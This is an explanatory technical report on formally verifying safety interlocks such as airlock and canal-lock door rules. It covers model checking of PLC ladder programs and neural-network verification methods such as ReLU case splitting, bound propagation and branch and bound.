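# Proving safety interlocks when the controller is a learned model

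## What a safety interlock is and what a proof of one claims

A safety interlock is a rule, enforced by a device or a program, that keeps a machine out of a forbidden combination of states. A simple example is the airlock, a small chamber with an airtight door at each end, through which people or goods pass between two spaces whose air must not mix. Either door may open, but never both at once, because air could then flow between the two spaces. Submarines, clean rooms and reactor buildings have airlocks, and a canal lock works on the same principle with water in place of air.

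Mechanical interlocks block the forbidden movement with solid parts. In older railway signal boxes, each lever moved a steel bar, and the bars of conflicting levers blocked each other, so a signalman who had pulled one lever could not pull the other. A trapped-key interlock uses one key for both doors, and the lock of an open door holds the key until someone closes that door. Electrical interlocks use switches that sense the doors' positions and relays that cut the current to the second door while the first is open. The US Department of Energy (DOE) applies the word "interlock" to methods as well as devices, and its *Interlock* entry lists both a door-position switch and key trapping. In a software interlock, a program reads the position sensors and decides which door may move. It usually runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly runs its program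 in a fixed order.

Such a program consists of written rules, and engineers can prove that it never permits the forbidden combination. A learned controller gets its behaviour from trained parameters, usually those of a neural network. It contains no written rules to reason from, so engineers need other methods to prove the same thing.

### The lock gates of the Princess Marijke complex

The Princess Marijke complex, near Wijk bij Duurstede in the Netherlands, joins the Rhine to the Amsterdam-Rhine Canal. It has two locks and a flood barrier. When the river runs high, the barrier closes and ships go through the locks. Each lock has a pair of gates at the river end and another pair at the canal end. Every gate has a paddle, a smaller opening that lets water in or out until the levels match.

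Groote and Volk (2025), in *A formal specification of the desired software behaviour of the Princess Marijke*, specified how the software that controls these gates should behave. The core of the interlock is that neither the gates nor the paddles at one end of a lock may open while the gates or the paddles at the other end are not closed. They split this into four requirements, one for each pairing of gates and paddles. A fifth requirement allows a pair of gates to open only if the water is at the same level on both sides.

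Groote and Volk modelled the controller in 374 lines of mCRL2, a language for describing systems that react to events. The model covers every command an operator can give, every reading a sensor can return, including "failed", and the orders the controller then sends to motors and lights. It has 1.6 × 10¹⁵ states. They then wrote 53 requirements as logical formulas and ran a model checker, a program that determines whether a formula holds for everything the model can do. The checks exposed a number of oversights in earlier versions, which they repaired. All 53 requirements hold on the final version, and each check took between 4 minutes and 31 hours.

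Groote and Volk's result applies to a model of the design. They worked mainly from public documents and deliberately did not discuss the model in detail with Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that runs the locks, so the result does not directly establish anything about the code that moves the real gates. Writing the rules precisely also raised questions that nobody seems to have settled. For example, the Dutch standard requires the traffic lights to turn red when a lock enters emergency mode, but it is unclear whether an operator may turn them green again before the emergency ends. The experts Groote and Volk asked said only that the question was interesting and relevant.

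### Orders to the doors and positions of the doors

"The doors are never both open" can mean two different things. The command property is that the controller never orders both doors to open in the same step, where a step is one round of reading the sensors and issuing orders. The door property is that the two physical doors are never both off their closed position. People inside the airlock care about the door property. The command property is much easier to prove because it concerns only what the controller computes, but it does not imply the door property.

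The gap appears when a door takes time to close. Suppose each door takes four steps to open or close fully. Door A is open, someone requests door B, and the controller orders A to close and B to open at the same time.

| Step | Order to A | Order to B | A open by | B open by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | close | open | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | close | open | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | close | open | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | close | open | 25% | 75% |
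| 4 | close | open | 0% | 100% |

No row contains two orders to open, so the command property holds throughout. The door property is false at steps 1, 2 and 3, because both doors are off their closed positions. Holding back the order to B until A's sensor reads "closed" fixes this, but the argument then has to cover the sensor and the movement of the door as well as the controller.

The gate rule at the Princess Marijke complex falls somewhere between the two properties. Its formal version refers to orders and sensor readings, not to the gates' positions. If a gate's sensor reads anything other than "closed", or the gate receives an order to open, the controller may not order the opposite gates to open until that sensor has read "closed". But a gate that has just received the order to open is still shut for a moment, and its sensor may correctly read "closed" in that moment, after which the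 formula no longer forbids opening the opposite gates. The controller that Groote and Volk modelled would not open them then, because it keeps the first gate on record as opening or open until an operator orders it to close.

### The vocabulary of a proof

A state is everything about the system that affects what happens next. For the airlock, it consists of the position of each door, the current command to each door, and whatever the controller has stored. Each step takes the system from one state to the next.

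A safety property is a claim that something bad never happens, and a finite run of steps is enough to refute it. The command property and the door property are both safety properties. A controller that never opens any door satisfies both. This is one reason to also check liveness properties, which are claims that something useful will or can still happen. For example, Groote and Volk's list includes the requirement that it is always possible to let a ship pass.

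An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it always holds. The door property itself is usually not preserved by every step. If both doors are closed and both have just received the order to open, the property holds, but one step later it does not. A stronger condition is that at least one door is closed and under no order to open. Every step preserves this condition if the controller orders a door to open only when the other is closed and under no such order, whether issued earlier or in the same step. The door property then follows from the stronger condition. Much of the work in verification is finding conditions like this one.

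A counterexample is a concrete input, or sequence of inputs, that makes the system violate the property. The run in the table above is a counterexample to the door property, and an engineer can replay it to see what went wrong.

The remaining two terms describe the verifier, the program that takes a controller and a property and tries to determine whether the property holds. A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property in its class. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. A program that tries a thousand random door sequences and then reports that the airlock is safe is unsound, because an untested sequence might open both doors. Soundness matters more for an interlock, because an unsound verifier may certify a controller that opens both doors, while an incomplete one may fail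 to certify a good controller, which is expensive but not dangerous.

### What testing leaves open, and what a proof assumes

Operators of real airlocks rely heavily on tests. One specification for a nuclear plant, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), requires staff to verify at least once every six months that only one door in each airlock can open at a time. Even much more frequent testing can miss a fault. *When Open Door Policies at Nuclear Plants Go Awry* (Lochbaum, 2015) collects a year's worth of cases in which both doors at an entrance to a reactor building stood open, although one should always be closed to keep radioactive material in. After one such case, at the Dresden plant in Illinois, workers cycled the doors about 300 times in 24 hours without reproducing the fault or finding its cause. Those clean cycles are limited evidence of reliability, because an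 interlock with an independent 1 per cent chance of failing on each cycle would still pass all 300 about one time in twenty.

Exhaustive testing is even harder with software. A tester who visited a million states of the Princess Marijke model every second would need about fifty years to see them all. The model checker can cover them all because it handles very large sets of states together. Its result applies to every sequence of commands and readings that the model allows, including those no tester would have thought to try.

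A proof does not cover requirements that nobody wrote down. An earlier project had automatically generated a controller for the same complex from a list of requirements that lacked the rule that the flood barrier must not move during an emergency, so the controller could start the barrier's engines in emergency mode. Simulation did not reveal the omission, which became known only when Groote and Volk pointed it out. A proof that the controller met the listed requirements would have succeeded even though the barrier could still move during an emergency.

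A proof about the controller covers the sensors and doors only through assumptions. Lochbaum writes that at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, the magnet on one door was so strong that the interlock circuit registered the other door as closed when it was open. At Quad Cities in Illinois, a bent locking bolt defeated the interlock, and at LaSalle, also in Illinois, a mounting bolt worked loose and fell out, disabling an electromagnetic lock. His account is second-hand and brief, but the plants' own reports contain similar events. The NRC's *LER 79-004/03L-0 on 790206* (2021) attributes a February 1979 incident to a cable too loose to work the locking mechanism. According to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for June 22, 2015* (2015), two interlocked doors at Quad Cities were again open at the same time three months after Lochbaum wrote. In February 2019, another plant told the NRC that an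 interlock failure had left both doors of an airlock open for about five minutes. Pressure stayed within limits and no radioactive material escaped. Where these accounts name a cause, it is a physical part, so even a correct proof of the interlock's logic would not have prevented the failure.

A model can account for some sensor failures. In the Princess Marijke model, a gate whose sensor reports a failure counts as not closed, and a failed water sensor counts as unequal water levels, so a sensor known to be broken keeps the gates shut. The model does not account for a sensor that reads "closed" when the gate is open, so the strong magnet would have defeated this specification too. The proof also assumes that the computer carries out the program as written. This assumption can fail for a neural network, because the computer rounds numbers and the proof may have assumed exact ones.

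### What a learned controller computes, and why anyone would use one

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. In the networks that researchers most often verify, that function is the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer with input x therefore produces max(0, Wx + b), where W holds the weights and b the constants, and the result is the next layer's input. The last layer often omits the ReLU. For an airlock, the input might be the door positions, the chamber pressure and the waiting requests. The output might be one score per door, with a score above zero treated as an order to open.

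Nobody chooses the weights by hand. A training program adjusts them a little at a time, over many examples or trial runs, so as to reduce an error or increase a reward. Why this matters for an interlock is visible even in a network far too small to be useful. Let a and b be the urgency of the requests at doors A and B, neither of them negative, and let the scores be

score A = max(0, a − b) and score B = max(0, b − a).

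Both scores could be positive only if a were larger than b and b larger than a. The command property therefore holds for every input, and the proof takes one line. Training, however, would tend to find weights near these and not exactly these, for instance

score A = max(0, 1.02a − 0.99b) and score B = max(0, 1.01b − 0.98a).

A tester who tries one request at a time sees correct behaviour. But when both requests are made at once, with a = b = 1, both scores are 0.03 and the network orders both doors open. The same happens whenever the two requests are within roughly 3 per cent of each other. Anyone can find the fault in this example by hand, but a working controller may have thousands of weights or more, spread over several layers, and reading them will not reveal such a fault.

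Keeping two doors from opening together takes only a few lines of PLC code, so the reasons to use a learned controller lie in the rest of the job. One is throughput. A lock or a goods airlock handles more traffic if the controller predicts arrivals and starts levelling the chamber at the right moment, and good rules for that are hard to write by hand. Another is energy, since every airlock cycle loses some conditioned air, and pumps and fans cost more to run at some hours than at others.

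The third motive is faster computation. Some plants use a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step: it predicts the effects of many possible sequences of orders and picks the best sequence that violates no constraint. This can take too long, or need a bigger computer than the cabinet beside the machine can hold. Engineers then train a network to imitate the optimiser's answers using a fixed and modest number of multiplications. The interlock was one of the optimiser's constraints, but the network learns only from examples, so training that makes the average error small can still leave inputs on which it orders both doors to open.

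## How an interlock is proved when the program runs in a fixed order

A PLC repeats the same scan continuously. It copies all its inputs into memory, runs the program once from top to bottom, and then sends the results to the motors and valves. *ESBMC-GraphPLC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) gives a typical scan time of 1 to 100 milliseconds. The copied inputs do not change while the program runs, and a value written partway through reaches the doors only if nothing later in the program overwrites it. A proof about the orders that the doors receive can therefore check only the values at the end of each scan, which depend only on that scan's inputs and on what the program stored in earlier scans.

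### Two rungs that keep two doors apart

Engineers write many interlocks as ladder diagrams, a notation that imitates relay circuits. A ladder diagram is a stack of rungs. The contacts on a rung test variables, and the coil at its end stores the result. Two rungs are enough for a simple airlock:

```
rung 1:  outA := reqA and closedB and not outB
rung 2:  outB := reqB and closedA and not outA
```

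Here reqA means someone is requesting door A, closedA means A's sensor reads "closed", and outA is the order to open A. Suppose both doors are closed, both have requests, and neither has an order yet. Rung 1 makes outA true. Rung 2 then reads that new value, so outB stays false.

The same holds for every other combination of inputs. Rung 2 can make outB true only if outA is false at that moment, and nothing changes outA between rung 2 and the end of the scan. So no scan ends with both outputs true, which is the command property.

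Now suppose a controller evaluates both formulas at the same moment, using the outputs from the previous step. In each formula the other output is false, so both outputs become true. The table shows the two controllers while both requests persist and both sensors keep reading "closed".

| Step | In order: outA | In order: outB | At once: outA | At once: outB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false | false |
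| 1 | true | false | true | true |
| 2 | true | false | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | true | true |

The formulas are identical in both cases, so the proof depends on the order in which the controller evaluates them. This order also breaks the tie, so door A has priority here, and door B would have priority if the rungs were swapped.

Real plants come close to simultaneous evaluation when the two halves of an interlock sit in separate channels that exchange signals once per cycle. Pakonen's *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking* collects faults from industrial instrumentation and control (I&C) projects. In one design, an operator took a channel out of service by turning a switch, and a signal to the other channel then prevented its removal from service. If both switches turned at exactly the same time, both channels went out of service, because each received the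 other's signal only on the next cycle. The original model had 118 blocks and 2.2 × 10²⁴ reachable states.

Misreading the execution order can also make a correct program appear unsafe. *ESBMC-PLC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes a verifier for ladder diagrams and reports its results on a public set of test programs labelled with their expected verdicts. One program, a textbook interlock that keeps a motor from running forwards and backwards at once, was labelled unsafe. The label came from a translator that gave each rung the coil values from the previous scan. On a PLC, the second rung reads the coil value that the first rung has just written, so the interlock holds. Dantas and colleagues corrected the label after their tool proved the program safe.

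In the airlock program, the proof of the command property uses only one contact, the "not outA" in rung 2. The sensor contacts help enforce the door property but do not guarantee it, because a door that has just been ordered to open can still read "closed" for a moment, as at the Princess Marijke locks.

### The scan as a loop with arbitrary inputs

A model checker cannot run a ladder diagram directly, so a translator first turns the program into a loop. For the airlock it looks like this:

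```
outA := false;  outB := false
repeat forever:
    reqA, reqB, closedA, closedB := any values
    outA := reqA and closedB and not outB
    outB := reqB and closedA and not outA
    assert not (outA and outB)
```

Each pass through the loop is one scan. The words "any values" make the checker consider every combination of inputs afresh on every pass, including combinations that working doors and sensors could never produce. A proof therefore still covers the program's orders if a sensor reads "closed" at an open door, as happened at the Duane Arnold plant, but it doesn't cover the doors' actual positions.

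The translator must decide which variables the outside world controls. If it treated closedA and closedB as stored variables that start false and never change, neither output could ever become true, and the assertion would hold trivially. ESBMC-PLC first checks the program's input declarations, then hardware addresses. If neither gives an answer, it treats any variable that the program reads but never writes as an input. This last rule can cause a false alarm, but it cannot make the check miss a violation.

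The variables outA and outB keep their values from one pass to the next, as they do in the memory of a PLC. The assertion comes last because only the final values reach the doors. *Software Verification with PDR* (2019) makes the same point about loops in general, that an invariant may fail partway through the body as long as the end of each pass restores it. If rung 1 lacked its "not outB" contact, both outputs could be true for an instant between the rungs, but rung 2 would clear outB before the values reached the doors.

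Checking the interlock only at the end of each scan leaves two gaps. ESBMC-PLC does not run the check until the first scan has finished, so it misses a program that powers up with both outputs true and clears one of them during that scan. And if a scan never ends, the program never reaches the assertion. *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes this second problem in two public collections of sabotaged PLC programs. The saboteurs had left the valve interlocks alone and inserted a loop that runs forever once a sensor takes a certain value. An interlock check would have passed every sabotaged program, so a separate check is needed to show that each scan terminates.

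### Searching a few scans, then proving all of them

Bounded model checking searches for a violation within a fixed number of scans, k. The checker copies the loop body k times and gives each copy fresh variables. For one scan of the airlock this produces

outA₁ = reqA₁ and closedB₁ and not outB₀

outB₁ = reqB₁ and closedA₁ and not outA₁

The checker adds the violation, "outA₁ and outB₁", to the formula and passes the result to an SMT solver, which searches for values that make a formula true. No such values exist here, because outB₁ requires outA₁ to be false. If the two rungs ran at the same time, the second line would end in "not outA₀", and the solver would return a counterexample in which all four inputs are true and both old outputs are false.

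Some faults take several scans to appear. In one of Pakonen's cases, only one of three redundant subsystems may be out of service at a time. An operator takes the first out of service, then turns its switch back at the exact moment of turning the second switch, and does the same with the second and third. Only one switch is on at any time, but all three subsystems end up out of service.

A bounded search that finds no violation proves only that the first k scans are safe. If a loop eventually ends, a large enough k covers every iteration, though that k may be impractically large. *Model Checking C Programs with Loops via k-Induction and Invariants* (Rocha, Ismail and colleagues, 2015) gives a short summing program that a bounded checker may have to unroll 2³² − 1 times. A PLC's loop never ends, so no k can cover every scan.

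Ordinary induction proves an interlock by showing that its safety property is an invariant, meaning that it holds after every scan. The base case shows that the property holds after the first scan, and the step case shows that if it holds in any state, it still holds after one more scan. *Implementing and Evaluating Candidate-Based Invariant Generation* (2016) traces this treatment of loops to early work by Floyd. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (2021) describes how railway engineers verify signalling rules in the same way.

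The step case can fail for a program that is perfectly safe. Suppose the airlock program first decides which door to grant and sends the order one scan later:

```
outA := grantA;  outB := grantB
grantA := reqA and closedB and not grantB
grantB := reqB and closedA and not grantA
```

All four variables start false. The two grants are never both true, for the same reason as before, so the two outputs are never both true either. But the step case does not rule out a state in which both grants are true and both outputs are false. Although the program can never reach that state, it satisfies the command property, and one scan later both outputs are true.

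The step case of k-induction assumes that the property held in k consecutive states, rather than just one, and shows that it holds in the next. The base case checks the first k scans. The delayed airlock program passes with k = 2 because the second assumed state is the result of a scan. Every scan ends with at most one grant, so the next scan orders at most one door. An engineer can get the same result with ordinary induction by adding the invariant "never both grants" to the property.

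### Where the order comes from

All of this assumes that the translator has put the rungs in the order the PLC runs them. PLCopen XML, the file format engineering tools use to exchange ladder diagrams, has a textual form that lists the rungs in that order. Its graphical form, which common editors export, contains only boxes with coordinates and the wires between them, so a verifier has to derive the same order from the drawing as the PLC's software does.

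The execution order is easy to get wrong. *ESBMC-GraphPLC*, an earlier paper on the same tool, took the order from a list of the coils attached to the right-hand edge of the diagram. Beremiz, an open-source editor that produces code for PLCs, instead uses each coil's position on the page. The current tool does the same and rejects drawings whose rows are too close together to determine an order.

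A stairwell-light program supplied with CONTROLLINO, a PLC board, fails because its coils run in a fixed order. Pressing a button should switch a stored variable on if it is off, and off if it is on. One coil sets the variable if it is false, another resets it if it is true, and both are active in the scan in which the button goes down. The set coil runs first. The reset coil then reads the new value and clears it, so the variable is false at the end of every scan and the button never turns on the light. If the reset coil ran first, the button could turn the light on but never off. The toggle would work only if both coils used the old value, but running the rungs that way breaks the airlock. ESBMC-PLC warns the user when a set coil and a reset coil for the same variable can both fire in one scan.

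Translators can also change a program in other ways without anyone noticing. The first version of ESBMC-PLC accepted graphical files but found no rungs in them, so it checked an empty loop in which every variable stayed false and reported every property as proved. *K-ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) reports that a later version dropped the timer from the stairwell program. That version certified that the light never stays on in an empty corridor, although the timer exists to keep it on for a while after someone has passed. Such a verifier is unsound in the sense of the previous section, even if its solver is reliable. The current paper lists 17 defects found during development. Six of them could have led the tool to report a false property as proved, and each of the six has been repaired or the tool now refuses the programs concerned.

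### What ESBMC-PLC proved

Dantas and colleagues ran the current tool on 241 labelled ladder programs, many of them variants of one another. It proved 127 safe, all at k = 2, and correctly found violations in 90. It rejected 17 because they use features it does not model. It reported the property as proved for the remaining seven, but a second check found an arithmetic overflow, so Dantas and colleagues did not count those verdicts as correct. No verdict contradicted a current label, though the verdict on the motor interlock would count as an error under the labels used before the correction.

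The tool lets users write an interlock directly as mutual exclusion, meaning that at most one of the outputs x₁ to xₙ can be true at a time. For two doors this is the same as "not all at once", but for three it is stricter, because "not all at once" would let two of them open together. The tool also checks that each output in the rule can become true, since an exclusion between two pumps holds trivially if one of them never runs. Of the 207 properties put through checks of this kind, two were trivial in this sense.

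An engineer could instead compile the ladder diagram to C with MATIEC, an open-source compiler, and verify the C code with the same model checker. That route found 82 of the 83 violations that ESBMC-PLC had found by k-induction, but it proved only 2 of the 127 programs that ESBMC-PLC had proved safe. The cause is the same as in the delayed airlock program. MATIEC gives every variable a flag that can freeze its value. No program in the set raises the flag, but the step case starts from an arbitrary state, which may include outputs frozen at arbitrary values. When Dantas and colleagues added by hand the facts that no variable is frozen and that certain blocks are enabled, the C route proved 117 of the 125 safe programs on which it had failed. The advantage of ESBMC-PLC is therefore mostly that nobody has to write such facts, although the C route failed on five timer programs even with them.

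Agreement between two routes through one model checker is weak evidence that the verdicts are right, so Dantas and colleagues also compared them with those of PLCverif, a tool from the physics laboratory CERN that engineers have applied to a neural network as well. PLCverif translates PLC code into a mathematical model with arbitrary inputs and passes the model to one of several existing checkers (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, 2022, *PLCverif*). With NuSMV as the checker, it could run 207 of the 208 programs to which the correctness argument for ESBMC-PLC applies, and it agreed with ESBMC-PLC on all 207, finding 124 safe and 83 unsafe.

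There is much less evidence for industrial code. The people who built the tool and the test set wrote 217 of the 241 programs, and 114 of the 127 proofs concern programs that store only true-or-false values. Dantas and colleagues also collected 413 ladder programs by other people on GitHub, mostly teaching and hobby projects. The tool accepted 115 of them. For 104 of these, they could compare one scan of the translated loop with one scan of MATIEC's C code, and the two always matched. But these programs came without properties to prove, and half had six elements or fewer.

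### Properties that depend on history

All 127 proofs succeed at k = 2, the first value at which ESBMC, the underlying model checker, tries the inductive step, so the result does not show that each proof needs two scans of history. ESBMC's developers changed the inductive step to fix a wrong verdict, and it now has to show that even the first scan from an arbitrary state cannot break the property. If that fails, a larger k does not help. The two-rung airlock program passes because any scan from any state ends with at most one order. ESBMC would not prove the delayed version, although textbook k-induction does.

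Dantas and colleagues measured this limit with two families of programs. In one, two redundant channels pass the same input through n stages, one stage per scan, and the final outputs must agree. Textbook k-induction needs k = n, because a disagreement between stages can take that long to reach the outputs. In the other, two counters count the same pulses up to n, and their outputs must agree. No value of k is enough here, because counters with different counts can go any number of scans without a pulse before one pulse makes their outputs differ. A proof needs the invariant that the two counts are equal.

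ESBMC-PLC found the fault in every faulty version, with counterexamples of up to 47 scans, but proved none of the correct versions. PLCverif with NuSMV proved all the correct versions, each in at most 16 seconds, because NuSMV computes which states the program can reach and checks only those. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues name numeric variables as a main obstacle to computing the reachable states, since a single 16-bit input has about 65,000 possible values.

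An airlock may have to respond within a set time, and whether it does so also depends on history. For a controller whose scans last between 10 and 30 milliseconds, bounded checking of a two-second deadline covered only nine scans before reaching its 300-second time limit. After Dantas and colleagues supplied invariants linking the timer to the deadline, k-induction proved exact deadlines for timers of up to 20 seconds in under 0.2 seconds each. So far this works only for a single timer, not for a chain of timers or the stairwell program.

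### What "no fixed order" can mean for a learned controller

A learned controller can run inside the same outer loop, reading sensors, computing and issuing commands, but the body of the loop changes. Saying that the body has no fixed order can mean three different things, and each removes a different part of the proof.

A feedforward network also runs in a fixed order, passing its input through a set sequence of layers. But the units in a layer use the previous layer's results, not each other's. If the last layer produces both door scores, the scores resemble two formulas evaluated at once more than two rungs run in sequence, and no step corresponds to the "not outA" contact. If the door commands exclude each other, they do so because of the weights, which were slightly off in the small trained network of the previous section. The proof is easier in one respect if the network stores nothing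 between steps. It needs no induction, because a proof for every input to a single pass covers every step. But it may have to account for the whole network, whereas the proof for the ladder program needed only one contact.

In other models, the number or order of internal steps varies. One model may repeat a calculation until its values settle, and a language model may write a longer or shorter text before it answers. The body of the scan then contains a loop of unknown length. An engineer has to prove that this loop ends, or impose a limit, before relying on an assertion at the end of the scan. If the parts of a model update in no set order, the proof also has to cover every possible timing. Testing a few orders can miss a failure, as in the two-rung program, which is safe with either rung first and fails only when both run at once.

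The order of a network's additions may vary between runs even when its layers and steps are fixed. A unit may add up thousands of products, and parallel hardware splits that sum into parts and may combine them in a different order each time. The order would make no difference if the numbers were exact, but with rounded numbers a change in order can push a score very close to zero across the threshold for opening a door.

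## Proving that a network never commands both doors open

For a feedforward network that stores nothing between steps, the command property means that no single pass on an allowed input makes both door outputs positive. The property concerns only inputs and outputs, so it can be stated without describing the network's internal computation.

Fink, Adiego and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, describe the general form of this problem. An engineer chooses a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and a verifier checks whether the network maps everything in X into Y. For the airlock, Y contains every pair of outputs in which at least one is zero or negative. In practice the verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in X that makes both outputs positive, and proves the property if it can show that none exists.

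A network with two inputs is enough to show how the search works. Let a and b be the urgency of the requests at doors A and B, each between 0 and 1, and let

h1 = ReLU(a − b) and h2 = ReLU(b − a)

yA = h1 − h2 − 0.1 and yB = h2 − h1 − 0.1

The network commands a door to open if that door's output is above zero. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, h1 is 0.5 and h2 is 0. This makes yA 0.4 and yB −0.6, so only door A opens.

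### Splitting every ReLU into two cases

For a ReLU with input z and output h, either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0. Both cases are linear, so choosing one for each ReLU reduces the network to a list of linear equations and inequalities. A linear solver can then determine whether any a and b satisfy that list together with yA > 0 and yB > 0.

The example has two ReLUs and therefore four combinations of cases:

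| a − b | b − a | What follows | Can both open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | h2 = 0, so yB = −(a − b) − 0.1, at most −0.1 | no |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | h1 = 0, so yA = −(b − a) − 0.1, at most −0.1 | no |
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | a = b, so both outputs are −0.1 | no |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | a = b, so both outputs are −0.1 | no |

This proves the command property. Changing −0.1 to +0.1 in both outputs makes yB in the first row 0.1 − (a − b), which is positive whenever a exceeds b by less than 0.1. The solver then returns a counterexample such as a = b = 0.5, where both outputs are 0.1 and the network commands both doors open. The same happens for any two requests less than 0.1 apart, which make up 19 per cent of all possible pairs.

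The safe version opens neither door when the requests are within 0.1 of each other, so two equally urgent requests could wait forever. The command property does not rule this out.

Listing all the combinations is impractical for larger networks, since even 32 ReLUs have about four billion combinations. An SMT solver therefore chooses a case for one ReLU at a time, works out the consequences, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Some solvers also record which choices caused the contradiction, so they never try that combination again.

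A mixed-integer solver needs a different encoding. It represents the case of each ReLU by a variable d that must be 0 or 1. If z is known to lie between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

Setting d = 1 forces h = z, and d = 0 forces h = 0. The solver then looks for the largest t that satisfies t ≤ yA and t ≤ yB. For the safe network this maximum is −0.1, so the property holds with a margin of 0.1. For the altered network it is +0.1. The solver first lets d take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy and can only overestimate t. If the overestimate is already negative, no cases need checking. A small gap between l and u for every z keeps the overestimate low.

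### Following ranges through the layers

Bound propagation finds such bounds. It starts with the allowed range of each input and computes a range for every unit, one layer at a time. In the example, both a − b and b − a lie in [−1, 1], so h1 and h2 lie in [0, 1]. The largest possible yA combines the largest h1 with the smallest h2, and the smallest combines them the other way round:

yA lies in [0 − 1 − 0.1, 1 − 0 − 0.1] = [−1.1, 0.9]

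The range for yB is the same. Both ranges include positive numbers, so they neither prove the property nor produce a counterexample.

Intervals are often too wide because they don't account for the fact that units depend on the same inputs. Better methods keep some of that dependence. A method called CROWN encloses each unit between two linear functions of the inputs. For a ReLU whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper bound is the line joining the ends of its graph, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower bound can be h ≥ 0 or h ≥ z. Other tools use geometric shapes such as zonotopes, which represent how several quantities vary together.

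None of this improves the two ranges in the example, because they are already exact. yA is 0.9 when a = 1 and b = 0, and yB is 0.9 when the inputs are swapped. Any airlock controller that can open each door on some input has this problem. A proof has to use the fact that the two outputs are never high on the same input, which separate ranges do not express.

It helps to bound a combination of the outputs. If both outputs were positive, their sum would be positive too. Adding the two intervals gives [−2.2, 1.8], which is useless, but adding the formulas first gives

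yA + yB = (h1 − h2 − 0.1) + (h2 − h1 − 0.1) = −0.2

The ReLUs cancel, so the sum is negative for every input, which proves the property without a case split. When the ReLUs do not cancel completely, a verifier may have to weight the two outputs differently. Any positive weights prove the property if the weighted sum has an upper bound of zero or less.

The same idea repairs the trained network from the start of the report, which opened both doors at a = b = 1. Before the ReLU, its scores are 1.02a − 0.99b and 1.01b − 0.98a, which add up to 0.04a + 0.02b. For inputs up to 1, this sum is at most 0.06. If a door opened only when its score exceeded 0.03, both doors could open only if the sum exceeded 0.06, which is impossible for these inputs. The repair depends on the input range, because at a = b = 2 both scores are 0.06 and both doors open again. Whoever chooses X must make sure that the real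 sensor and request signals cannot leave it, for example by adding code that cuts off larger values before they reach the network.

### Branch and bound

A branch-and-bound verifier first computes bounds for the whole input region. If the bounds rule out both outputs being positive at once, it is finished. Otherwise it tries some concrete inputs to look for a counterexample, splits the problem into smaller parts, and repeats the procedure on each part. Smaller parts have tighter bounds, so many need no further splitting.

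In the example, splitting the inputs once, along a = b, is enough. If a ≥ b, then b − a is at most 0, h2 is 0, and yB lies in [−1.1, −0.1], so door B stays shut. If a ≤ b, then by the same argument yA lies in [−1.1, −0.1], so door A stays shut.

The verifier must apply the condition a ≥ b to both ReLUs for this to work. If it records only that the first ReLU has a nonnegative input, its interval for b − a remains [−1, 1], and yB can still appear to reach 0.9. For this reason, the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, uses the conditions from earlier splits when it computes its linear bounds.

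A verifier can also divide the input range instead of choosing ReLU cases. It divides the square of possible inputs into four equal squares and keeps dividing any square it cannot decide using intervals. It can immediately prove a square safe if one request is at least as urgent as the other throughout that square. Squares along the line a = b remain undecided until their sides are shorter than 0.1, which takes four rounds of division. The verifier examines 61 squares in total.

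Without the 0.1 margin, dividing the inputs would never end. The outputs would be a − b and b − a, which still cannot both be positive, but on every square along the line a = b, however small, the intervals for both outputs would reach above zero. Splitting on ReLUs always ends, because each ReLU has only two cases and a fully split network is linear. A verifier that splits this way and solves the linear cases exactly is complete for ReLU networks. Dividing the inputs often works well when there are only a few of them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool, PyRAT, that divides the inputs for small networks and splits on ReLUs for larger ones.

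### What NP-completeness implies

Deciding whether a ReLU network can ever order both doors open is NP-complete. If the answer is yes, a computer can confirm it quickly when told which ReLUs are active in a case where both doors open, because only a linear problem remains. A fast method for answering every such question would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP, including thousands of scheduling and logic problems for which nobody has found a fast general method.

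The second part follows from a translation of logic puzzles into networks. In the 3-SAT problem, the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(r − p − q) is then 0 if the clause is satisfied and 1 if it is not. To discourage values between 0 and 1, the network also computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for every input x, which is 0 at both ends and positive in between. Call the sum of all clause units V and the sum of all the in-between penalties W, and let

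yA = ¼ − V and yB = ¼ − W

Both outputs can be positive only if the clauses have a solution. The allowance of a quarter lets inputs differ slightly from 0 or 1, but rounding them still gives a correct solution. A verifier that could quickly determine whether any given network can ever command both doors open could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

A particular controller may still be easy to verify. NP-completeness concerns how the time needed grows with network size in the worst case. A trained airlock controller is one fixed network, and many of its ReLUs may stay in one case over most of the input range, so the verifier never has to split on them. Even networks designed to be difficult can be manageable. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on networks that encode random 3-SAT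 puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four tools settled all 100 puzzles, with a limit of about 100 seconds for each.

A proof that the network never commands both doors open can be harder to check than a proof that it sometimes does. An engineer can confirm that it does by running the network on a single input that causes it. A proof that it never does may consist of a very large number of cases, and nobody knows how to make such proofs short in general.

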